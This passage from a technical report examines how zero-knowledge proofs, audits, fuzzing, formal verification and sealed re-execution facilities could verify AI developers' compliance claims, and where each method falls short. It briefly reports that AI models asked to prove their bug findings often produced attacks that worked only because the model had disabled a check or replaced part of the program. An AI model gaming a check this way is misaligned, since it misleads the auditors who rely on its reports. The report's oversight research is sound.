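Electricity measurements have a similar weakness. If each chip draws 700 watts, 4 million chip-hours use 2.8 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. This would be hard to hide from the electricity supplier in an undeclared data centre, but in a declared one the meter would show the same total whether the chips had trained a model or answered questions.

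Chips are also harder to count than coins. Zcash's rules fix how many coins exist, and every copy of the ledger contains the same total. Factories keep making chips, and companies resell them, rent them across borders and scrap them. An inventory depends on records from chipmakers, customs offices and cloud companies, which can be incomplete. A developer could also rent chips that are in somebody else's inventory.

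Network records are the closest to the training run itself. But in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the zkVM would do much of the comparison between the traffic and the developer's claims, and a missing check in its hashing circuit could let a developer match false claims to a genuine recording. To guard against a faulty proof system, the auditor would need a check that doesn't rely on it, such as comparing the volume of traffic with the volume that the declared number of steps should produce. The recording device would also miss any servers it was not connected to.

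An inventory of computing resources would miss forged proofs of many claims that regulators care about, because those claims are not about total computing use. Filtering a dataset for dangerous material takes little computing compared with training on it, so a developer that skipped the filter and forged the proof would use almost the same chips, power and bandwidth as an honest one. A forged proof that the registered model produced a certain answer would not show up either, since one answer uses a tiny part of a data centre's capacity. The same goes for a forged test score.

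For these claims, a regulator knows which company made each proof, so it can demand new proofs made with the repaired circuit, which Zcash cannot do. A company that forged the old proofs could not supply the new ones.

A forged proof is harder to detect if the company hasn't kept the records behind it. Saving the weights and inputs for one answer or one test score is cheap, but storing the weights for every step of a large training run is not. If the company says it has deleted the records, the regulator can't tell an honest gap from a dishonest one, which is the same problem Zcash's developers had with lost coins. The regulator could reduce this problem by deciding before training starts which records the company must keep, and for how long.

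## What a sound proof still leaves unproved

Even if every circuit contains all its checks and no verifier accepts a forged proof, a valid proof shows a regulator only that the committed model gave the stated output, or that the checked training steps followed the committed procedure. The regulator must still take other things on faith, including whether the public gets the same model, and these make up the system's *residual trust*. EZKL makes software that turns models into circuits, and its *Security* page calls zkML "just one component of an overall cryptosystem".

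### Which model the public gets

Parties other than the company under audit could also tamper with an online service. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples, a routing service that substitutes another model to save money and an attacker who alters the reply in transit. A proved test score rules out none of this tampering, because it covers only the answers to the test.

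*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the commitment to check that the model in service is the one that was tested. The developer publishes its test results with proofs that include a hash of the weights. Later, a customer or auditor can pick an answer from the service and ask for a proof that weights with the same hash produced it. Because the developer makes these proofs only on request, it can still reply to customers at normal speed.

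Each proof covers a single answer, but proofs of randomly chosen answers can give evidence about the rest. If a company used a different model for 1% of its answers, an auditor who picked 459 answers at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling also reduces the computation needed for proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that takes 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove a 4,096-token exchange with a 32-billion-parameter model. It is much faster than most earlier systems, but still takes 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

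Solberg's verifier also needs some information from a source other than the company it is checking. A public registry has to supply the commitment to the weights and a fingerprint of the circuit's other constants, such as its lookup tables. The user's own software has to convert the text into tokens, and it must see every token, including any instructions the company placed before the user's question. The user also supplies the random number used to choose among the likely next tokens. Cantina similarly advises builders of zkML systems to tie proofs to a committed model, not to a model's name.

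Anyone can download an open-weight model and recompute its registry entry. Outsiders cannot do this for a secret model, so a regulator needs another way to link the entry to the model it examined. If the regulator's evaluators tested the model by hand, they could request proofs for some of the answers they received and register the commitment in those proofs.

Systems differ in how much of the reply they cover. Sable's circuit includes the random choice of each token and the rule for when to stop. Without a stopping rule, the first half of a valid answer would also count as valid. According to Solberg, a proof from Anthropic's system, FlashProve, covers one token by default, the most likely continuation of a text. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a valid shorter one.

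Sable does not let companies keep their hidden instructions secret, as they usually do. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge either, so Solberg recommends the current version only for open-weight models. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of commercial models cannot check the hidden prompt, the numerical precision or the amount of hidden reasoning. Song's early-stage design aims to prove replies from a company's ordinary serving software while keeping the prompt and reasoning secret. One of its main measured proofs covers a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song has not finished showing that the faster version hides everything it should.

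### The integer copy and the original model

Most zkML circuits prove computations on an integer copy of a model. If a company serves the floating-point original but runs the proof on the integer copy, the proof covers a computation that did not produce the customer's answer.

Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, with the 16-bit original on a standard set of Wikipedia text. The two disagreed on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions, and the integer version's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with its 16-bit counterpart at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

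One different token can change the rest of an answer. If the two versions of Qwen disagreed independently at 13.7% of positions, a 20-token answer would have about a 5% chance of matching in both. Real answers would probably match more often, because a model's own text is easier for it to predict than Wikipedia's, but long answers would still often differ. An auditor who requested a proof of a floating-point answer could therefore find that the integer circuit gives a different one, even though the company was honest.

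Other measurements are more encouraging. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a system for delegating a model's matrix multiplications, reports a perplexity within 0.04% of the reference for two Qwen models. *ZKTorch* (2025) found that its quantised models performed about as well as the standard versions on benchmarks. Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam and within 1.7 on school mathematics. But average scores can hide changes in individual answers, and none of these results show whether the integer models still refuse dangerous requests.

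Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, tested nine language models to find which approximations reduce quality. Models tolerated coarse rounding of their weights much better than of their intermediate values. Lookup tables for non-linear functions could do more harm than either. In several large models, the main problem was one kind of table, for the inverse square root used to rescale values between operations. Making only that table more precise brought these models close to their original quality. The tests left some operations, such as attention scores, in floating point, so a complete integer model might lose more quality.

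A company can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself, as Solberg proposes. Every rounding step and random choice then follows a fixed rule, and the proof covers exactly what the user received. But this makes the service slower. Solberg's integer software took 1.86 seconds on a request that took an optimised 8-bit version of the model about 1.1 seconds. Regulators would also have to run their safety tests on the integer version, since results for the original might not apply to it.

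The alternative is to prove the floating-point arithmetic directly, which Yoon and colleagues estimate could make proving an inference more than 1,200 times slower. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept integer copies for inference but not for training, where they would check random samples of the chips' own arithmetic.

The special circuits in these proofs have to imitate a particular chip. Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips add numbers in different orders and round differently, so each type currently needs its own hand-built circuit. If a circuit's description of the chip were wrong, an honest developer could fail the check. It is an open question how many tests are needed to confirm that a description matches the hardware.

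### Work that the developer did not declare

A proof can show that a developer carried out its declared work correctly, but not that it did no other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats these as separate tasks, and divides the second into accounting for all the computing in known data centres and making sure that there are no hidden ones.

The training design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs the auditor's recording device because more proofs about the developer's own records could not reveal work that those records leave out. The servers in a large training run have to exchange results at every step. If the developer fixes the communication settings, the inputs to a step fully determine its traffic, so the developer can regenerate that traffic later and show that it matches the recording. The auditor can check how many steps the run had without a cryptographic proof,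 by comparing the number of recorded exchanges with the number of declared steps.

Matching the contents is harder because the data travel in a format set by Nvidia's communication library, which has no stable public specification and changes with the settings. To deal with this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a modified version of the library, a small audited program between the library and the network card, or an official mode from Nvidia. Their security analysis also assumes that nobody has compromised the device and that it does not collude with the developer.

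The table lists what the design does not yet cover.

| Not yet covered | Reason | What an extension would need |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token | The model chooses which parts to use during the run, so the developer cannot declare the exact computation in advance | A commitment to the choices at every step, and a fixed rule for ties |
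| Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers | The training data do not exist until the model writes them | Commitments to the random seeds, the reference model and the scoring rule |
| Training across several sites | Different organisations may control the links, so the auditor cannot watch them all | A way to reconcile records from several devices |
| Traffic between chips inside a server | The device sees only the cables between servers | Secure hardware that hashes this traffic on the chips |

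Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that these could be added without a new design. But they also write that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important for the most capable systems, so the current design covers a shrinking share of what regulators want to check. Its running total of operations would also omit reinforcement learning and fine-tuning after pre-training, although California's law counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold.

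Mixture-of-experts models look like the easiest of the four. Sable already proves inference for one with 30 billion parameters, always breaking ties in favour of the lower-numbered expert. But it uses only integer arithmetic, and a proof of training would also have to cover the backward pass and the chip's own rounding.

For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that can be scored mechanically, such as by checking whether code passes its tests. If another AI model does the scoring, the developer has to prove that model's training too. Handling traffic inside servers depends on chipmakers, because Nvidia's current secure mode has neither the interface nor the speed for it.

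Even a complete version could not find undeclared data centres, which takes other methods, such as inspections and intelligence.

### Claims that depend on a classifier or a test

A regulator may want proof that a developer trained its model without dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the narrower claim that a public classifier (a program that labels each text as dangerous or harmless) flags less than a stated share of the dataset. The zkVM would run the classifier on random entries from the committed data.

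Suppose the dataset has a billion documents, and the classifier examines a sample of 10,000 and flags none. If it would flag 0.046% of the whole dataset, the chance of this result would be only 1%. The auditor can therefore be 99% confident that the true share is below 0.046%, but the classifier could still flag nearly 460,000 documents in the full dataset. Proving that it would flag none requires proving that it examined every document.

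The result also depends on how good the classifier is. If it recognises 90% of dangerous documents and the dataset had 1,000 of them, a developer who removed everything it flagged would still train on about 100. The proof would be valid, and the developer might believe the data were clean.

Auditing claims about the content of training data would probably cost far more than auditing a compute threshold. Dangerous text takes up no more space than harmless text, so it leaves none of the signs that can reveal hidden compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect such audits to need closer to 500 full checks of training steps. By their estimates, that would cost about $7 million, hundreds of times as much as auditing a compute threshold.

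Proofs of test scores have a similar limit, because a proved evaluation is, as South and colleagues write, "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Their example is facial recognition, where high overall accuracy can hide much better results for white and male faces than for others. If the developer publishes a proof for every test answer, outsiders can look for such patterns later, but they could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. A single proof of the overall score keeps the answers private, so outsiders can't use them to find the patterns.

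Some tests are also hard to put into a circuit. On a coding benchmark, for example, the model writes a program and the tester runs it. A developer who wants to keep the program secret has to prove that the model wrote it, that it ran correctly and that it passed.

Tests for dangerous abilities raise a further problem, because the developer wants a low score. A proof can show that the model failed with the testers' prompts, but better prompts, extra tools or a little fine-tuning might have raised its score. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same point about technical rules in general. Even if a regulator can verify that a model scored below a limit, it needs a separate analysis to decide whether the limit reduces the risk.

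### Honest runs that fail

A developer can follow every rule and still fail a check, because chips occasionally make mistakes without reporting them, for example by flipping a bit in a result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A training run the size of Llama 3.1's takes about 10 million chip-hours, so it would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 errors.

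If a chip made an error in one step, an error-free rerun of that step would not match the hashes the developer published for the values computed after the error. Reruns of later steps would still match, because they start from the stored weights.

If the run had 100,000 steps, errors would affect 0.1% to 1% of them. The suggested 10,000 checks of single operations would land on an affected step about 10 to 100 times, and some of those checks would probably fail. Under the security analysis, the auditor must reject the run if the developer cannot open a sampled value, and may not pick another sample. An auditor who applied this rule strictly would probably reject most honest runs of that size.

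Nobody can tell from a single flipped bit whether a fault or a person caused it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to find statistical tests that can distinguish the two by looking at many errors together. Natural errors should be random, apart from clusters around known causes such as faulty memory or overheating, while deliberate changes should show more structure. They call this an open problem and say researchers first need to measure how errors are distributed on current chips.

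Until such tests exist, a regulator would have to decide how many failures to allow, and any allowance would also let through deliberate deviations of the same size. A developer's explanation for an error would be more credible if the developer had found and logged the error before the auditor revealed which steps it would check.

Ordinary rounding differences are easier to handle, because the developer can force its chips to add numbers in a fixed order. The committed description of the run also names the chip type, the matrix-multiplication routine and the version of the attention software. A developer that replaces its chips or updates its software may be unable to reproduce an old step exactly, so it has to keep the old setup working until the audit ends.

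The developer also has to keep the data. The analysis treats a missing record as non-compliance, whether the developer deleted it or a disk failed. For developers that store only the most recent weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest auditing the run in stretches and finishing the checks on each stretch before the developer deletes its records.

Proofs of inference can fail for honest companies too. Song reports no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix operations from five models. If errors occur independently, this result is consistent with a false rejection rate of up to about 1.6 per million, so a service checking many millions of blocks could occasionally reject an honest result.

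Sable avoids rounding differences because its integer function always gives the same result. But on some inputs an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, so the function has no defined answer and the company cannot supply a proof. A customer can confirm this by running the function if the model is open-weight, but with a secret model would see only a refusal, which could equally come from a company that did not want to prove its answer. Solberg suggests that customers count the refusals for each prompt.

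## How proof systems are audited, tested and formally verified

Companies that make proof systems usually hire outside experts to look for soundness bugs before a release. Some also run automated tests that imitate a dishonest prover, or use software to prove mathematically that a circuit is correct. These methods have found many serious flaws but missed others. A regulator relying on such a review would need to know which code it covered and what kinds of mistake it could have found.

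### What an audit covers

In an audit, a small team reviews one fixed version of the code, usually for a few weeks. *Auditing Report for Ziren zkVM* (Ferles, Pailoor and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. Three analysts from the firm Veridise spent five weeks in late 2025 reviewing Ziren, a zkVM that the company ZKM adapted from SP1.

The report lists the exact version and folders the analysts examined. They assumed everything outside those folders worked correctly. They read the code that handles memory and system calls (a program's requests to the machine around it) by hand, and checked arithmetic and jump instructions with a formal verification tool called Picus. They also fed the software random programs to try to crash it.

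The analysts listed 23 findings: seven critical, one high, ten medium, two low, two warnings and one informational note. (The summary page lists eight critical findings, not seven.) ZKM then addressed 22 of the 23, and the report gives the code version that contains each confirmed fix.

Two of the critical findings came from the same ineffective constraint. Ziren records events such as memory accesses in tables, where each row has a flag that should be 1 if the row is in use and 0 if it is padding. The constraint required the flag's cube to equal its cube, which is true of any number. A dishonest prover could have set the flag to 2, for example, and counted a memory access twice. The repaired circuit accepts only 0 or 1. A reviewer skimming the old code could have missed the error because the flag did have a constraint.

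Veridise rates findings by how much damage a flaw could do and how easily someone could exploit it, so a flaw that would break the whole system is rated high instead of critical if exploiting it takes a complicated series of steps. That makes some sense for software that anyone can attack, but a regulator would need to treat every soundness bug as critical, because an AI developer with a reason to cheat would have skilled engineers and plenty of time.

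Audit reports usually state their limits. Ferles and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee that there are no other serious flaws. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zeko's circuits* notes that its reviewers looked at the circuits but not the wider system that uses them, and recommends a follow-up audit once the code is stable.

*Tooling Engagement Report for ZKsync Airbender* (Pailoor, Dominguez and Neal, 2026) describes a review that Matter Labs ordered of its zkVM, Airbender. Three analysts spent 21 person-weeks mainly building and running tools, and read only selected parts of the code by hand. They found six problems, three of them critical.

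One critical flaw arose because some constraints took effect only when the code called a certain function, and one circuit never called it. A dishonest prover could have faked the results of comparisons and jumps. An earlier version of the code had a safeguard against this mistake, and the analysts recommended restoring a similar one. The other two critical flaws were in the verifier code that combines separate proofs. This code did not require all the proofs to use the same random challenges. Matter Labs fixed the three critical flaws but not the three minor ones, which affected unused code or situations it considers out of scope.

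Some companies hold a public contest instead. For a month in autumn 2025, anyone could search 42,043 lines of SP1's code for flaws and compete for rewards. Code4rena's *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) lists one high-severity finding and seven medium ones. The high-severity flaw was in a circuit that checks whether a number is within range. The circuit split the number into two parts and limited the size of each, but did not require the parts to make up the original number. The check therefore restricted nothing, and the report recommends fixing it with one equation.

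One of the medium findings also affected soundness. Two verifiers did not check that a proof relied on Succinct's approved list of circuits for merging proofs. A dishonest prover could have used a list that included a circuit with missing checks. The bugs described in the other six findings could crash or stall the software, or make it reject valid proofs.

### The review of ezkl

Auditors have also reviewed EZKL, a framework that turns AI models into circuits. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) records a security review in March 2025 that took 11 weeks of work. EZKL's README gives the audited version as 21.0.0, but the security page of its documentation still warns that the software "has not been audited". A regulator would have to find out which version a developer had used and whether the audited code had changed since.

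ezkl builds a new circuit for every model, so auditors can review the code that generates the circuits and some examples, but not every circuit it will ever produce. A mistake that appears only with an unusual kind of layer could escape them.

### How much audits miss

Published reviews of proof systems often list serious flaws. Halborn's *zkSync Era* reports one critical flaw in the circuits and verifier of a blockchain system after a two-month review in early 2023. Trail of Bits' *Scroll Euclid Phase 1* (2025) lists two high-severity flaws in another blockchain system after three weeks of work. One was that a circuit for merging proofs did not check the proofs' size. SP1's verifier later had a related flaw because it did not check table dimensions.

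| Review | Dates | Effort | Findings | Critical | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkSync Era (Halborn) | January–March 2023 | two months | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Scroll (Trail of Bits) | April 2025 | 3 weeks | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| SP1 (Code4rena) | September–October 2025 | one-month contest | 8, plus minor reports | not used | 1 |
| Ziren (Ferles and colleagues) | October–November 2025 | 15 person-weeks | 23 | 7 | 1 |
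| Airbender (Pailoor and colleagues) | February–April 2026 | 21 person-weeks | 6 | 3 | 0 |

All five reviews found at least one high or critical flaw. In the 2024 survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, 70% of the audit reports contained flaws specific to SNARKs. Companies choose what to have audited and often whether to publish the report, so these samples are not random. The findings suggest that code often contains serious mistakes when it is first audited.

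They are much weaker evidence of how many mistakes remain. A review may have few findings because the code is good or because the reviewers missed a lot. Ziren's 23 findings include nine ways to crash the software that analysts found in one round of random testing, so its total is not directly comparable with Airbender's six.

Comparing what different reviewers found in the same code can help estimate what they all missed. In the SP1 contest, four entrants reported the high-severity flaw, but five medium-severity flaws were each reported by only one entrant. One person reported three of those five, and the contest would have missed all three without that person.

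Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species were seen only once, the survey probably missed others. In this contest, five flaws were each found by only one entrant, and one flaw was found by two. From those counts, two common versions of the ecologists' formula give estimates of 5 and 12.5 undiscovered flaws. Eight findings are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the method assumes that the entrants worked independently. Most of the missed flaws would probably also be crashes. But the entrants' findings overlapped so little that a second month of searching would probably have turned up more flaws.

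Later discoveries of flaws provide firmer evidence. Earlier audits had failed to catch RISC Zero's missing register check, the first of Solana's hashing flaws, and an SP1 flaw in the circuit that merges proofs. The Orchard flaw went unnoticed for four years. These cases prove that audits miss critical flaws, but nobody can calculate how often without knowing how many audited systems still contain undiscovered flaws.

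### Testing with a dishonest prover

None of Ziren's own tests gave the verifier a proof of a false run, which is the usual weakness of tests with honest software. Veridise ran random tests on Ziren's basic circuit operations for 48 hours and found no problems, but these tests only checked that correct values passed, so they could not have shown that wrong values would pass too.

Arguzz, the tool that found the RISC Zero flaw, deliberately makes the prover misbehave. This requires programs whose correct result is known in advance. Hochrainer and colleagues create them by generating a random calculation and rewriting it in an equivalent form. For example, a mod (b + c), the remainder when a is divided by b + c, becomes a mod ((c + 0) + b). Arguzz puts both versions into one program that returns a success code if their results match and an error code if they differ.

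Arguzz first runs the program normally. If the zkVM crashes or the program returns the error code, the zkVM has a bug. Arguzz then runs the program again but changes one instruction mid-run, for instance by making it read a different register, and lets the run continue from the wrong value. If the program now returns the error code and the unmodified verifier still accepts the proof, the circuit is missing a check.

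Requiring the result to change prevents false alarms. If Arguzz changed 42 × 0 into 43 × 0, the answer would still be 0, and the verifier would correctly accept it. Arguzz also turns off the safety checks in the prover's software, since a dishonest prover could do the same. It targets rarely used instructions as often as common ones.

The three soundness bugs Arguzz found were all missing constraints. Besides the one in RISC Zero, a circuit in Nexus did not fully constrain the value written to memory to match the register it came from, and a circuit in Jolt let the prover choose the constant that an instruction loads. The other eight bugs affected completeness. For example, Jolt could not prove runs shorter than 256 processor cycles. When Hochrainer and colleagues later reran Arguzz on the faulty versions, it found all three soundness bugs again within 24 hours on four processors.

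Arguzz found no bugs in SP1, OpenVM or Pico, but this is weaker evidence of soundness for SP1 than for Pico. In SP1, 58% of the injected faults left the program's output unchanged, often because the run crashed, so those tests could not reveal a soundness bug. In Pico, every fault changed the output.

Arguzz also imitates only one kind of cheating, in which the prover corrupts the run and then uses the normal software to make the proof. Different tests are needed to find flaws that a prover could exploit by tampering with later steps, such as the messages that determine the random challenges. Arguzz therefore could not have found the hashing flaws that OtterSec reported in Jolt and Nexus in autumn 2025.

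The tool described in *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) adds a comparison between zkVMs by running the same program on several of them and on a trusted simulator of a RISC-V processor, then reporting any disagreement. It also injects faults as Arguzz does, but so far only into SP1, OpenVM and RISC Zero.

By August 2026, zkvmBlast had found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM, none of which broke soundness. Three prevented an honest prover from proving a valid run. In the other four, the zkVM departed from the RISC-V specification while running a program, but the proof system rejected the run. The tool also reproduced a known soundness bug in RISC Zero's memory checks, which RISC Zero fixed in version 3.0.5.

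One of the completeness bugs involved a register that always contains zero. The RISC-V specification allows programs to write to this register, but the result is discarded. SP1 version 6.0.2 ran such programs correctly but could not prove their execution if the discarded result was nonzero. On a blockchain, an attacker could use a bug like this to stall the network. Under an AI rule that required proofs, an honest developer affected by such a bug could not show that it had complied, and a regulator might suspect it of hiding something.

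### What AI auditors find

In 2026 several auditing firms began to use AI models to search for flaws. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, report seven bugs that models found in CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. Two of the bugs let a dishonest prover pass off a false statement as true in simple zero-knowledge proofs, in one case because the verifier used a security level that the prover had chosen.

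They first gave the models a simple prompt and then added instructions from their firm's experts. With the expert instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 found five bugs and GPT-5.3 found one. The firm's own AI auditor, zkao, found the last. GPT-5.3 was mostly good at confirming what Opus 4.6 had found. A few weeks later they repeated the scan with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and this time GPT-5.4 found more bugs and Opus 4.7 mostly confirmed them. A regulator therefore could not assume that the best model in one scan would also be the best in the next.

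The models judged severity badly, rating four of the seven bugs as more serious than Cloudflare did and one as less serious. Cloudflare's ratings are also biased, because its bounty programme considers the effect on Cloudflare's services. It rated the flaw in the security level low, although the flaw completely broke the soundness of the proofs. An organisation that relied on those proofs would have rated it much higher.

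OpenVM was harder for the models. Chaliasos and Pham scanned it with both generations of models, which reported several flaws as high or critical, but none could be exploited. They say the models struggled because a zkVM's parts depend heavily on one another. An AI agent that reads one folder may correctly conclude that its code is safe, even though that code relies on a check that another folder leaves out. zkao then scanned OpenVM for more than nine and a half hours and found the critical flaw in the pairing library. The firm sells zkao, so it has an interest in this comparison.

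People still chose which findings to pursue, confirmed that the flaws were real, worked out which projects they affected and contacted the developers. Chaliasos and Pham had hoped that a model could confirm its own findings by writing a working attack, but the attacks often worked only because the model had disabled a check or replaced part of the program. Checking these attacks took longer than checking the original report. After scanning more than 200 projects, the firm had over a thousand candidate findings, and the experts' time had become the main limit.

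AI models can also help human auditors by building tools. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how a Trail of Bits team spent six months having AI agents write software before it reviewed the Miden zkVM, which has its own programming language. One program translates Miden code into a more readable form, and another searches the code for suspicious patterns. The tools helped find a value that the code accepted from the prover without checking. A dishonest prover could have used it to forge signatures and steal funds.

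AI is harder to use on the mathematics behind a proof system than on its code, and a mathematical mistake like the one in Zcash's original setup can go unnoticed in a published paper. A model that reports a flaw in a program can test the claim by trying to make the program crash, but an expert has to judge a reported flaw in a written argument. *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Mai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to find and assess such flaws from written rules, which experts revise whenever a case shows that the rules are incomplete.

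### Bug bounties and attackers

Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws. RISC Zero paid $50,000 for the missing register check and $1,000 for a completeness bug that Arguzz also found. Nexus and Jolt had no bounty programme at the time, but both fixed the reported flaws quickly.

A bounty has to compete with what a flaw is worth to someone who would exploit it. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider with annual sales of $10 billion could be fined 3% of that, or $300 million. A flaw that let a dishonest developer hide a violation could therefore be worth far more to it than RISC Zero paid. A regulator could offer its own bounties, based on what a false compliance claim would cost the public. But a bounty won't attract a developer that finds a flaw and wants to keep it for its own use.

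Attackers can use the same AI tools as auditors. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it worked on, including major cryptographic libraries. This is a particular problem for AI regulation because the regulated companies build these models and can use them before anyone else, so a regulator's auditors might be searching for flaws with a weaker model than the developer has.

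Auditors do have some advantages, since they can inspect a verifier before anyone relies on it, and a regulator can require a new scan with the strongest available models whenever a better one comes out. Hornby found the Orchard flaw with a model released only a day earlier, so a clean scan from two days before the discovery would already have been out of date.

### What formal verification proves

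Tests and audits check some of the possible wrong values, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover all of them. For the neuron with secret weights, the theorem would be that any values satisfying the circuit's equations also satisfy y = 4w₁ + 5w₂, in arithmetic that wraps round at the prime. This follows directly from the equations a = w₁ × 4, b = w₂ × 5 and a + b = y. Without the equation for b, the theorem is false, and a proof-checking program would reject any attempt to prove it.

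A weaker property is easier to check automatically. A circuit is *deterministic* if it never accepts two different outputs for the same input. The neuron without its second equation is not deterministic, because it accepts both 2 and 100. Picus tries to prove that a circuit is deterministic or to find an input with two outputs, and nobody has to write down what the circuit should calculate.

Picus found three of the flaws in Ziren, two of them critical. One was in a circuit that counts the zeros at the start of a 32-bit number. The circuit handles 0 as a special case, and it tested for 0 using arithmetic that wraps round at a prime of about 2.1 billion. Two other 32-bit numbers, the prime itself and its double, also wrap to 0. For those two inputs, a dishonest prover could have given either the right answer or 32, the count for 0. A random test had about a one in two billion chance of picking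 either of them. The repair adds a constraint that rules them out.

After the fixes, Picus proved that all ten circuits it had checked were deterministic. But the other five critical flaws were in the memory and system-call code, which the analysts reviewed by hand. In one of them, ordinary memory instructions could read and overwrite the area that holds the registers. A determinism check might not have caught this, since the circuit could give the same result every time and still allow access it should forbid.

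Large circuits are difficult for such tools. Of 26 targets in Airbender, Picus proved 19 deterministic, found real flaws in two and could not settle five, most of them among the larger circuits. After the developers fixed the two flawed targets, Picus proved them deterministic too. The analysts had to supply Airbender's assumptions about its surroundings, because Picus would otherwise have reported flaws that could not occur in practice. If one of these assumptions were wrong, Picus could miss a real flaw.

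Proving that the output is also correct requires a written specification. For most zkVMs this is the public description of RISC-V instructions. The Ethereum Foundation's Verified zkEVM project aims to check zkVMs against it and eliminate their bugs by 2027. According to Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, Succinct and the company Nethermind have verified the core of SP1's newest design by proving that if a run satisfies the constraints, each instruction did what the specification requires.

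This work did not cover completeness, the property that every valid run can be proved, and SP1 had a completeness bug. The specification allows a program to jump to an address calculated as an odd number, which the processor rounds down, but SP1 could not prove runs that did this. A theorem about instructions also does not cover the code that merges and checks proofs, where SP1 version 6 had its two soundness bugs.

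The table summarises several efforts and what each leaves for others to check. Some of them use Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step.

| Target | What the work established | What a regulator would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ziren, ten circuits | one output for each input | memory, system calls, and whether the output is right |
| Airbender, 21 targets | one output for each input | five unresolved targets, and the analysts' assumptions |
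| SP1, core instructions | constraints enforce the RISC-V specification | completeness, proof merging and the verifier |
| Miden, much of the core library | 95 proofs in Lean that the code is correct | that the Lean model matches the real machine |
| FRI | soundness proof checked in Lean | the software that implements it |

Many zkVMs use FRI, a test that checks whether a committed string is close to a valid encoding. zkSecurity's *December* (2026), an issue of its online magazine, describes how AI agents helped translate a published soundness proof of FRI into Lean. AI agents also helped with the Miden proofs. This work used to take specialists a long time, so with AI help, formal verification may soon become practical for many more systems.

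The Zcash developers verified the repaired Orchard circuit before opening the new pool. Verifying the circuits would not have prevented the Veil Cash and FoomCash exploits, because those projects' developers had skipped part of the setup. The verifier code that applies the Fiat-Shamir transform also has to be checked separately, because the computer-checked proof of GKR soundness does not cover it.

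Some of this work would benefit AI circuits. A zkVM with verified instructions would be a better basis for proofs about a neural network, although someone would still have to check the program that runs on it. For circuits that ezkl and similar frameworks generate, verifying the templates looks more practical than verifying the finished circuits, which are much larger.

The eight special circuits that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for auditing training runs are more promising because they are small enough that a full proof of correctness may be feasible. Writing the specification would be the hard part. RISC-V has a public one, but someone would have to describe how a particular AI chip rounds and adds numbers. If that description were wrong, the proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to the real chip.

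## Re-execution, hardware attestation and statistical checks as alternatives

A regulator can also check a developer's claims without cryptographic proofs. It can run some of the work again, rely on statements that chips sign about their own software, have several parties do the same work and settle any disagreement, or test whether a model's answers look like those of the declared model. These methods avoid soundness bugs in proof circuits, and most take much less computation than a full proof. But the regulator has to trust something else, such as the security of a guarded room, a chipmaker, or the honesty of a second party.

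### Running the work again

Re-execution is simple if the checker has the weights and inputs, but developers want to keep these secret. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way for rival governments to rerun each other's AI work without seeing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, hosts the draft.

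*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting small devices on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The devices hash the traffic. The regulator receives only the hashes at first, while the developer stores the traffic itself. Later, the regulator picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer must bring the matching traffic, the weights and a record of how the servers ran into a sealed facility inside its own data centre.

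The facility contains at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the developer, one by the regulator and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and applies the agreed rules, such as a list of permitted models. Nothing leaves the room unless their results agree, and if there is no problem, the regulator learns only which hashes passed.

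Chips fast enough to rerun a large model are too complex for either side to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore suggests having a small, simple computer send the fast chip the inputs but not the output the developer claimed, then compare that output with the chip's own. This stops a tampered chip from passing by copying the claimed output.

Cankaya tentatively makes this facility plan A and zero-knowledge proofs plan B. Engineers could build the facility largely from existing parts, and it could run any checking program, including AI agents that look for banned uses. Proofs still take a lot of computation, most reveal the model's architecture, and nobody has yet reproduced all of a chip's rounding behavior inside one. Their great advantage is that no machine controlled by the regulator would handle the developer's secrets. Cankaya would switch to proofs if they became practical.

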